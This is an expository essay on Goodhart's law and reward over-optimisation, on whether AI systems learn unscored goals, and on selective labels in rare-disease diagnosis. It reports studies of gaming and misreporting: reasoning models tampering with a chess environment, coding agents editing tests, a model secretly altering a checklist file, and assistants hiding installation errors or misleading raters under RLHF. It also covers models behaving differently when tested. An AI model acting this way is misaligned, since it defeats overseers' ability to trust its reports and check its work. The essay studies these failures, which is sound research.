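| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure becomes less informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
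| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves centred on zero, the average goal among cases that score above a high threshold m is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, the goal makes up about two thirds of a high score on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, and prove that the average goal keeps rising with m whenever the goal's variance is larger than the error's.

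Without that condition, higher scores can go with worse results. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the same formula gives −m/4. A negative covariance means that the measure overstates value most where the goal is poorly met, as one would expect when a system raises its score by taking resources from unscored qualities.

### Rare but enormous errors

Errors can also do damage when they are unrelated to the goal. Suppose a faulty reward model adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand at random, while real quality varies by only a few points. Every answer that scores above 50 will then have received the extra points, and these answers will be no better on average than the rest. Heavy-tailed errors produce the same pattern, because extremely large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. However high the threshold, a score above it is more likely to come from a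 huge error than from outstanding quality.

Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a system for moving away from the model they started with. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained system and the original model, respectively, give answer x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A system can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence and still be no more useful than the original model.

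Training can raise the average reward with little divergence from the original model by making extreme answers slightly less rare. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers wrongly earns a reward of 1,000. If the trained system gives such answers 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 10 and the divergence is about 0.08. Now suppose one answer in a trillion wrongly earns a reward of a million. If the trained system gives such answers once in 100,000 times, its average reward again rises by about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. In both cases, nearly all the answers are as good or bad as before.

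If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the result reverses, and loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that a system could exploit with only a small divergence. Using the best example in 1% of answers would require a divergence of 13.35 and add less than 0.03 to the reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee also requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not. Designers can prevent the failure caused by heavy-tailed error by capping the reward.

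The damage also depends on where the largest errors occur, not only on the shape of the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. The goal then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

### Measures that work only in familiar conditions

A measure may also be accurate for ordinary behaviour and fail once a system behaves differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from traffic control. The measure tracked the designers' real aim under normal driving, but no longer did so when the optimised policy left cars stopped indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

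*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that penalises a policy for reaching situations that are unlikely under the original policy, with a proven lower bound on how much true reward improves. The strength of the penalty is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward and r is its correlation with the true reward under the original policy. The strength falls from 0.6σ at r = 0.8 to 0.31σ at r = 0.95, so a more closely correlated measure can be optimised more aggressively. Estimating r requires someone to judge true success in a sample of ordinary cases, which is possible even if checking takes a lot of work, but not if nobody can observe the goal.

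Both papers count a result as reward hacking only if it is worse than the original policy. By that standard, the feed's fall from 20 to 16 is not reward hacking, because the network is no worse off than when it started. This definition can miss much of the value that over-optimisation destroys.

### Experiments with reward models

Researchers can study over-optimisation by letting one model stand in for people. A large "gold" reward model supplies the true scores. A smaller reward model learns from a limited number of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, and the researchers then optimise for the smaller model's scores. In the best-known early study, published by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, the gold score first rose in proportion to √K, where K is the KL divergence from the original model, and then fell. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with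 methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, evaluators that reason more don't necessarily resist over-optimisation better.

The newest measurements show how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

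σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If K is small, the system stays too close to the original model to favour the best answers strongly. If M is small, it knows too little about which answers are best, and more optimisation won't help. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting K at about log(pM).

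They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then picked the answer that the smaller model scored highest out of N, and varied N to find where the gold score peaked. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The first two results are too close to determine the exact shape for that model.

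On either curve, the returns from extra data diminish sharply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

The judge in these experiments can score every answer, but people have no such judge when a goal is unobservable. More comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes about the judge's preferences, but they can't reveal a quality that doesn't affect those preferences. Aouad and colleagues also focus on the size of the peak, so their law doesn't predict how bad the results become beyond it. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

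### Should developers limit optimisation?

If optimisation helps up to a point and then does harm, developers could stop early. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that stopping early may be the only safe way to use a fixed reward based on outcomes with very capable systems. They imagine a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid and earns rewards for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes, which an agent acting at random would be far too incompetent to make, increase both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

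Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V, which they set no higher than the value of deploying a useless but harmless system. They prove that keeping the result above V requires a reward containing at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far V lies above the value people could expect if the system optimised an arbitrary reward.

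This requirement depends heavily on the inputs. If V is 0.5, the arbitrary reward yields 0.01 (including an allowance for its variability) and p is one in a million, the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real task.

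The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if outcomes in the same group are about equally attainable. But a group could be as broad as "the lights stay on", and a capable system could nearly always reach some outcome in it. That would make p close to 1 and the requirement very small.

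Their result on limited optimisation is more encouraging. No matter how little information the designer provides, some reward and some low strength of optimisation will do better than the harmless baseline, as long as the baseline leaves any room for improvement. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a suitable strength exists but doesn't identify it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can identify the peak in advance for general-purpose AI, because that would require knowing how the error behaves at extreme scores, and therefore knowing the true goal precisely. They want a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early with a safety margin or restricting the size of the model. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since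 Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed rewards, and ignorance of the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. Where a trusted judge can check a sample, developers can look for the peak as Aouad and colleagues did. Where no such judge exists, Maier and colleagues are right that developers can't find the peak from the reward alone, but then developers also have no measured point from which to set a safety margin.

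### The missing evidence of slow damage

Paul Christiano describes a slow catastrophe in which optimising measurable goals gradually ruins unmeasured ones. Sceptics reply that this damage should appear well before AI systems become as capable as people, and so should already be visible. At the end of the 2010s, they saw no clear sign of it despite years of widespread machine learning.

The sceptics also have a historical precedent. George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method of solving linear optimisation problems in the 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. On the sceptics' view, his experience is typical, because people usually try a new tool on everything, notice where it fails,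 and stop using it there.

However, Dantzig could read the recommendation before he ate anything. A system that acts on its own may do harm before anyone notices, and mistakes less obvious than 500 gallons of vinegar may go unnoticed for longer. Some defenders of Christiano's argument add that it applies only once AI systems run most of the economy, which would explain the lack of evidence but also postpone any test. Others think social media already provides the evidence. Stuart Russell has argued that a system rewarded for clicks can learn to make its users more extreme and therefore more predictable. It is much harder to establish that such systems caused the political harm he attributes to them than that they pursue clicks.

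There is now better evidence that AI systems exploit faulty measures. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models, told to beat a strong chess program, tampered with the game environment to register a win. Marklund and colleagues mention coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work. These examples give less support to the forecast of slow, widespread damage, because the failures were abrupt and researchers could see them. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known examples are benign and that designers can typically fix each one.

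Good results so far don't refute the forecast either, because in the feed example total value also rises before it falls, but they aren't evidence of future harm. To find out which view is right, somebody would have to check the neglected qualities directly, for instance by surveying a small sample of the network's users about their well-being every year and comparing the answers with the rising reward.

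## Can a system learn to serve a goal that nobody scores?

The social media feed in the previous section did nothing except raise its reward. Real systems are less predictable, because developers train them on a limited number of scored cases and then use them in many others. Their behavior in those other cases depends on what they learned in training, which could include serving a goal that was never scored. The argument against relying on this is that if two goals earn the same score in every case the trainer can check, the trainer can't tell them apart with any amount of such data.

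### Being correct and looking correct

Suppose a company trains an AI system to summarise medical research, and the person who rates the summaries reads English but not Japanese. She compares every summary of an English paper with the paper and never makes a mistake. A system could earn full marks either by reporting what each paper found or by reporting whatever the rater would accept as the finding. For English papers, both approaches produce the same summaries, because she accepts only accurate ones. But if a Japanese paper finds that a popular drug doesn't work, a system that aims for her approval will report that the drug works, because she expects it to and can't check, while a system that aims for accuracy will report the actual finding.

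Bayes' rule shows why more English papers don't help. New data multiply the odds of one hypothesis over another by how much more likely the data are under the first than under the second. Suppose the odds before training were 4 to 1 that the system would end up accurate and not merely approved of. Both kinds of system would write the same English summaries, so each summary multiplies the odds by 1, and they are still 4 to 1 after a million summaries.

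An accurate system and a system that tells the rater what she will accept score the same only if she makes no mistakes. If she misreads one kind of table and therefore rejects 1% of accurate summaries in favour of false ones, the accurate system scores 990 points out of 1,000 and the other scores all 1,000, so training pushes towards the wrong goal.

Something similar happens with real people. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators only a few minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate. Evaluators approved wrong answers more often, with increases of about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for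 programming.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of the argument that holds even when every score is right. They imagine an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody records sunshine, but the system may be able to infer it. The developers can score its answers about rain and wind, but they also want its honest best guess about the sun. Friedl and colleagues show that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest answer. Training may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluator and gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge true.

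The theorem applies to strategies that have no preference among "robustly capable" systems, meaning systems that do as well as possible on the training objective however conditions change. It therefore doesn't cover a method that selects for honesty by looking inside the system. It also rules out only the certainty of getting an honest system, so a strategy that produced one 99 times in 100 would be consistent with it.

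### When the rater sees only part of what happened

With the summaries, the rater could check some papers but not others. More often, she sees only part of every case. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads only the log. The assistant can install the software and let any errors appear in the log, install it with a command that suppresses error messages, or skip the installation. An empty log could mean that the assistant did nothing, or that it failed and hid the error.

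Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the user, no installation is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. Attempts succeed half the time, and the rater thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
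|---|---|---|
| Installs openly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does not install | 0 | −3 |

The feedback rewards the system for hiding errors, although installing openly is better for the user. To remove this incentive, the rater would have to suspect a hidden failure behind more than five out of six empty logs. The system improves its rating by making the rater overestimate its achievements, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

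A suspicious rater also causes problems. Suppose attempts succeed only one time in ten, and the rater believes that 90% of empty logs hide failures. The assistant should leave the computer alone, which has a value of 0. But the rater would score the empty log at −5.4, while an open attempt earns −3.9 on average. The assistant therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends his weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

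They prove that at least one of these two faults must appear whenever RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't truly best and the truly best behaviour isn't among those the feedback favours. The apparent value of any behaviour is its true value, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus her average underestimate. The learned behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that the rater's choices follow her beliefs about value apart from a standard form of random error, and that the system learns from unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that she doesn't know how the system tends to behave, because a perfect reasoner who did know could give correct average scores without reading the logs.

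Developers could sometimes correct the feedback if they knew what the rater believed when she saw each log. If G is the true value of each possible course of events and B is the table of her beliefs, her choices depend on G only through the product BG, which is her expected value for each log. If some other pattern of values G′ satisfies BG′ = 0, and a reward function could produce it, then G and G + G′ lead to the same choices. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such patterns the ambiguity.

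In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, all that can be learned from her feedback is that their average value is 6. Both could be worth 6, but a success without suppressed errors could also be worth 0 and one with suppressed errors 12, in which case the assistant should hide errors. In a second example, where the assistant could choose between a silent log and a long-winded one, the feedback was enough to determine the true values. When Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two examples with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF chose badly in all four. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of the three to luck.

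*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes more generally when the ambiguity disappears. The paper assumes that a person values an output by adding up its features, each with its own weight, and that developers know which features she believes she is seeing. In the medical summary example, suppose a is the weight on accuracy and b is the weight on polish. If the rater assumes that every polished summary is accurate and gives one a 10, developers learn only that a + b = 10. They then show her a clumsy summary that she knows is accurate, and she gives it an 8. So a is 8 and b is 2, and a polished but false summary is worth 2, even though she would have given it a 10.

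The ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the rater believes she sees can produce every combination that really occurs. So a goal that is hidden in the cases that matter most can sometimes still be learned from the others. Lang and colleagues also prove that, once the ambiguity is gone, a small enough error in the developers' account of her beliefs causes only a small error in the values they infer.

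This is an important exception to the argument from indistinguishability, but it solves only half the problem. Developers now know that a false summary deserves 2. To use that number in training, someone or something must still recognise which summaries are false. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to supply the necessary features, but they describe the idea as preliminary and leave testing to later experiments.

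A rater may also miss things that she could have seen with more time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the usual way of learning from comparisons can't distinguish a flaw that is hard to notice from one that hardly matters. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability of choosing answer A over answer B as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in their value. Suppose B contains a serious error, d is 3, and a careful rater chooses A 95% of the time. If only one rater in ten looks closely and the rest choose at random, A wins about 54.5% of comparisons. The formula then implies a difference of only 0.18, so the reward model learns to penalize the serious error about as little as a minor flaw.

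### What decides between the goals?

The indistinguishability argument seems to rule out learning that does happen. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of labelled photographs, yet programs trained on such photographs recognise new ones very well. They can do this because the design of the model and the training algorithm, as well as the data, influence what a system learns by making some rules easier to learn than others. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, has the same effect. In the summaries example, these influences set the odds of 4 to 1.

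There are reasons to expect training to favour a system that reports accurately over one that reports what the rater will accept. An accurate system needs to understand only the paper, while the other needs to understand the rater as well. Pretraining will also have given the model plenty of practice in connecting a study's data with its findings, and none with this particular rater. However, pretraining text contains many false beliefs, and knowing about common mistakes helps a model predict what people write. The model may therefore have already learned what an ordinary reader would find plausible. These arguments are too weak to establish which kind of system is more likely without experiments.

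Learning methods can pick the wrong rule. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields. "Find the cow" and "find the grass" may earn similar scores on those pictures, but a detector that relies on the background fails when a cow stands on sand. In this case, anyone can discover the mistake by testing the detector on a photograph of a cow at the beach.

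### Holding back some of the goals

Researchers normally keep some examples out of training to test whether a program has learned a general rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose doing the same with goals. Developers write many separate requirements instead of trying to express everything they want in one reward. Each requirement specifies how to measure failure, which cases to measure it on, and how much failure is acceptable. One might be that, for papers full of tables, no more than 1% of the summaries misstate a number. Another might be that the summaries keep the warnings about side effects. The developers train the system on some requirements and test whether it also meets the ones they held back.

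The system is judged by the share of requirements it violates. Once it satisfies the limit for numbers, getting more numbers right doesn't improve its result and can't make up for leaving out side effects. This weakens the pull toward the easily measured task that caused the trouble in the multitask model. It also lets developers give a rare but dangerous situation as much weight as they like.

Testing a finished system takes a manageable amount of work. Suppose developers measure failure on a scale from 0 to 1 and want evidence that the system misses no more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1. According to one of the paper's theorems, they can draw 120 fresh requirements at random, try each on 35 fresh cases, and accept the system only if it passes all 120. A system that falls short of the standard has at most a 5% chance of getting through. (A good system might fail too, if it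 only just meets some of the limits.)

Training is harder. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that repeatedly trains a new model with more weight on the requirements that earlier models failed, then picks one of the models at random for each use. They prove that this method meets every training requirement on average, provided that one model could meet them all with room to spare and that each round of training reliably succeeds. With 100 requirements and a guaranteed margin of 0.1 in each round, their theorem shows that about 24,000 rounds are enough, though far fewer might be needed in practice. The guarantee covers only the requirements used in training.

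How many requirements a system must train on before it will meet new ones is an open question. The simplest available answer comes from a standard bound that counts all the models training could produce. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, it would take about two trillion training requirements to ensure that the success rate on them is within 5 percentage points of the success rate on all requirements. Neural networks usually generalise much better than such bounds suggest, but no theory reliably predicts how much better.

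The test cannot include a goal that nobody can score, because each of its 120 requirements, including those the developers held back, needs a measure of failure. Passing shows that the system serves goals its trainers kept from it. To conclude that it also serves goals they couldn't have supplied, we must assume that the two kinds of goal are alike in whatever makes learning carry over. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recognise that their guarantees are only as good as the collection of requirements. They suggest that an AI system could help to write the collection, with the risk that this system and the one in training share blind spots.

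### Experiments on transfer

Researchers study unscored goals by choosing something they can score and keeping the scores out of training. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues (2024) tuned open language models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using questions that ranged from third-grade science to college level. The models often did about as well as models trained on the hard questions. Easy questions are also cheaper to label, and people make fewer mistakes when labeling them. The result is encouraging for tasks where difficulty is the only obstacle to scoring. It is less informative about the Japanese papers, because correctness meant the same thing in the easy and hard questions and nothing in the training rewarded an answer for looking right.

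A harder test uses an unreliable supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model on a much smaller model's answers, mistakes included. They compared the result with two scores: the small model's own, and the large model's after training on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a large model that scores 70% after training on the small model's answers has recovered half the gap. The large models consistently outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2 and the training method encouraged it to be confident when it disagreed with that supervisor.

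Burns and colleagues had much less success in training reward models for a chatbot, where simple training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is the most worrying of their results, because developers most need to extend human judgement of open-ended answers. They also warn that their set-up differs from the real problem in two ways. A large model may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors, because people wrote its pretraining text. That text also contains examples of people doing the tasks well, which makes the knowledge easier to bring out than knowledge no person has.

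Training can also carry over from one subject to another. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were trained on human feedback, sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about computer code, although the training data contained few examples of either. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a harmful kind of transfer in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

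The code was equally insecure in both versions, but in one it would come from an assistant that deceives users, and in the other from an assistant that helps a teacher. This fits the idea that models learn whole patterns of behaviour in pretraining and that a few scored examples can bring one out. Developers might use this to get good behaviour that they never scored, but carelessly chosen examples can bring out bad behaviour instead. These models are all several generations old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

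### The mover and the vase

People routinely rely on others to serve goals that nobody scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the robot that was rewarded for moving boxes and ignored the vase in its path with a human mover hired on the same terms, a fixed amount for every box and no mention of vases. She would walk round the vase. Her written contract is as incomplete as the robot's reward, but courts and custom add implied terms, which are obligations the parties didn't write down. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and she might also feel ashamed.

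Designers can't solve the problem by giving the robot a list of these terms, because what it should do depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors need urgently for injured patients, most people would want the mover to hurry and let the vase fall. But the vase could be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would prevent their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn in each situation, and to count predicted condemnation against an action. This differs from learning one person's preferences, because a norm belongs to a group and can bind people who would prefer to ignore it.

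They made this proposal in 2018, before language models were in wide use. The first half now looks much more achievable. Pretraining text includes many accounts of broken heirlooms, angry customers and apologies, so a designer no longer has to explain that vases are fragile or that their owners mind when they break. But a model can learn a norm without giving it weight. The reasoning models that tampered with a chess game to register a win had presumably learned from their training text that this is cheating, but the unwritten rule didn't stop them. Denison and colleagues (2024) likewise found that a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge so that it would appear to have completed a checklist.

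Implied terms also bring back the original problem. If the mover breaks the vase while the owner is out and cares only about the penalty, she can avoid it by hiding the pieces and lying about what happened. The rules "avoid what people would condemn if they knew" and "avoid what people will find out and condemn" require the same conduct whenever somebody is watching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that people internalise norms and feel guilt even at an imagined judgement. They cite Adam Smith's impartial spectator, through whose eyes a person can look at her own behaviour. An AI system would need a spectator of this kind who knows all the facts.

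Developers can at least train a system on judgements by people who know all the facts. A rater can't see what happens in every empty house, but she can read a story in which a mover hides a broken vase and say that hiding it was wrong. The story tells her everything relevant, so approval and accuracy don't diverge as they did with the Japanese papers. Developers can therefore score honesty about hidden events without observing the events. But a system that judges the story correctly may still act badly when the vase is real.

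### How could anyone confirm success?

Some things nobody can observe at first become observable later. Friedl and colleagues mention the planet Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. His observation confirmed that the planet existed and gave people better reason to trust the same kind of calculation about other things they couldn't see.

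The company in the summaries example could similarly hire a translator after training to check the summaries of a random sample of the Japanese papers. If the translator finds no false summaries among 300, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its Japanese summaries are false. This works because the sample comes from the cases that the rater couldn't check, and because the system wrote the summaries without any information about which ones would be checked.

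The second of these conditions can easily fail. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a system can respond to a sign that it is being tested, a finite series of behavioural tests can't establish which goal it has. The tests only narrow the possibilities to a group of systems that would all behave the same way under test but might behave differently elsewhere. Even a slight difference in how people phrase test questions would be enough of a sign, if the system is flexible enough to react to it. A system could also behave this way without scheming, merely because it has become too accustomed to the style of the tests. Santos-Grueiro still regards behavioural tests as useful for finding failures and for measuring how well a system complies under particular conditions.

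Checking past work avoids this difficulty if the work came from ordinary use and the system couldn't tell which pieces would later be examined. It can't help with a goal that nobody will ever be able to observe, as with job applicants whom a company rejected. For those goals, the evidence has to come from similar cases or from inside the system. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out finding evidence inside the system, but an examiner who claims to have found honesty there also needs a way to check that claim, starting with questions whose answers people already know.

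## How far can the diagnosis of rare diseases be delegated?

The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Researchers have identified more than 6,000 such diseases, about 72% of them genetic. *ZebraMap* puts the number of people with one at 263 to 446 million worldwide. Most doctors will never see a patient with a given rare disease, so a system that covers all of them could be very useful. But training or testing such a system requires knowing which patients really had a rare disease, and often nobody knows this.

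*Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 European countries. On average, 4.7 years passed between the first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. Half the patients were diagnosed within about nine months, but a quarter waited more than five years. In 73% of cases, doctors had at least once blamed the symptoms on something else or not taken them seriously.

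These figures leave out everyone still waiting for a diagnosis, because the survey covered only confirmed diagnoses. *The Experiences of Patients With Rare Diseases in Pennsylvania*, a survey of more than 1,200 people, has the same gap, so neither survey shows how many patients never receive a diagnosis. Genetic testing finds a cause in fewer than half of cases, though some of the remaining patients are diagnosed in other ways. *Meeting Patients' Right to the Correct Diagnosis* distinguishes patients with a known disease who haven't reached the right doctor from patients whose disease nobody has yet described. Better use of existing knowledge could help only the first group.

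If the average wait for a diagnosis leaves out people who are still undiagnosed, it can even rise when diagnosis improves. Suppose nine patients each waited one year for a diagnosis, and a tenth has been waiting for 30. If a new test identifies the tenth patient's disease, the average rises from 1 year to 3.9. Faye and colleagues warn against judging a health system by this average alone. They found shorter waits in eastern, central and southern Europe (3.1 years) than in northern Europe (5.4 years), and suggest that patients in the poorer countries may get a diagnosis either quickly or not at all.

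### Why missed cases leave no record

Suppose a doctor tells a woman with a rare muscle disease that she has chronic fatigue. Her record lists chronic fatigue, as it would if the doctor were right. If he had instead told a woman with chronic fatigue that she had the muscle disease, a specialist would probably have tested her for it and found the mistake. Missed cases tend to end the testing, so they are less likely to be found than false alarms, which tend to lead to more tests.

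When one hospital misses a rare disease, another may diagnose it years later without telling the first. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 113 patients who were eventually diagnosed at one of two Chinese hospitals. About 96% had already sought help elsewhere, and on average they arrived 40 months after their first symptoms. In a 2020 comparison of Chinese patients and doctors, *How Do Patients and Doctors Perceive Medical Services for Rare Diseases Differently*, 72% of patients but only 34.5% of doctors said that getting a diagnosis was difficult. One possible reason for the gap is that doctors don't hear about the patients they failed to diagnose, though the two groups may also have defined "difficult" differently.

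Hospitals usually record diseases with standard codes, but *MIMIC-RD* (2026) points out that many of these codes don't correspond to entries in the main databases of rare diseases. A researcher who counts cases by code will therefore find too few, even if every diagnosis was correct.

### Why accuracy is a bad score

A test that is 99% sensitive and 99% specific flags 99% of the people who have a disease and clears 99% of those who don't. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, then among a million people, 100 are ill and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 people it flags are ill, which is about 1%.

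A program that never diagnoses the disease is wrong only about the 100 people in a million who have it. This makes it 99.99% accurate, while the test is only 99% accurate. Training that rewarded every correct answer equally would favour the useless program.

Designers can fix this by penalizing a missed case more heavily than a false alarm. The test catches 99 patients whom the program misses but raises 9,999 false alarms, so it scores better if the penalty for a missed case is more than 101 times the penalty for a false alarm. However, the penalty for a missed case applies only when the training data show that the patient had the disease. If the program misses the disease of the woman whose record says "chronic fatigue", its answer would still be scored as correct.

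The same test works much better for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having the disease. In a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 10 has it, about 92% of those the test flags are ill. A good result in such a clinic is therefore weak evidence of how well the test would work if a health service used it on everyone.

Low prevalence also makes it hard to find missed cases by checking a random sample, as an employer might do with rejected job applicants. The test clears 989,902 people, one of whom is ill. A hospital that re-examined 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding that person.

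### When only some patients have a known answer

Suppose 100 patients have a rare disease, but doctors only ever confirm it in 30. A system identifies 27 of those 30 and 21 of the other 70. Its developers can check only the 30 confirmed cases, so they measure a sensitivity of 90% when the true figure is 48%.

A gap like this can arise because doctors are more likely to confirm a disease when its symptoms are typical, and typical symptoms are also easier for the system to recognise. Even if the developers knew that there were 70 other patients, they could conclude from the confirmed cases only that the true sensitivity was between 27% and 97%. They could also choose the wrong system, because a rival that found 24 of the 30 confirmed patients and 42 of the others would have a measured sensitivity of only 80%, but a true sensitivity of 66%.

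Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where an earlier human decision determines which cases get an answer. According to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), it also affects research on lending, hiring and child welfare. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least the 1980s. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, and researchers then use those patients to evaluate another test.

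A system trained on selective labels can also learn something false. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how this happens with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The condition is common, but doctors can confirm it only with an invasive test. Some forms are visible on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, while others can occur with a normal ECG.

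Suppose 10% of patients have a hidden form of the disease, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. Another 30% of those with abnormal ECGs have a visible form, which nobody with a normal ECG has. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among patients with normal ECGs, they test 90% of those with the hidden form, who tend to have alarming symptoms, and 10% of the rest.

| ECG | Share ill among tested patients | Share ill among untested patients |
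|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 40% | 40% |
| Normal | 50% | 1.2% |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients will predict a higher risk for those with normal ECGs than for those with abnormal ones. This is correct for the tested patients, because doctors had a good reason to test the ones with normal ECGs, but it is badly wrong for untested patients.

Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in real data. They trained three models on patients who had undergone the invasive test, to predict whether doctors would later open or bypass a blocked artery. They scored the models on a scale where 1 means a model always ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on tested patients. Nobody knew which untested patients had the disease, so for them the researchers used serious heart problems or death within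 30 days as a substitute. The scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

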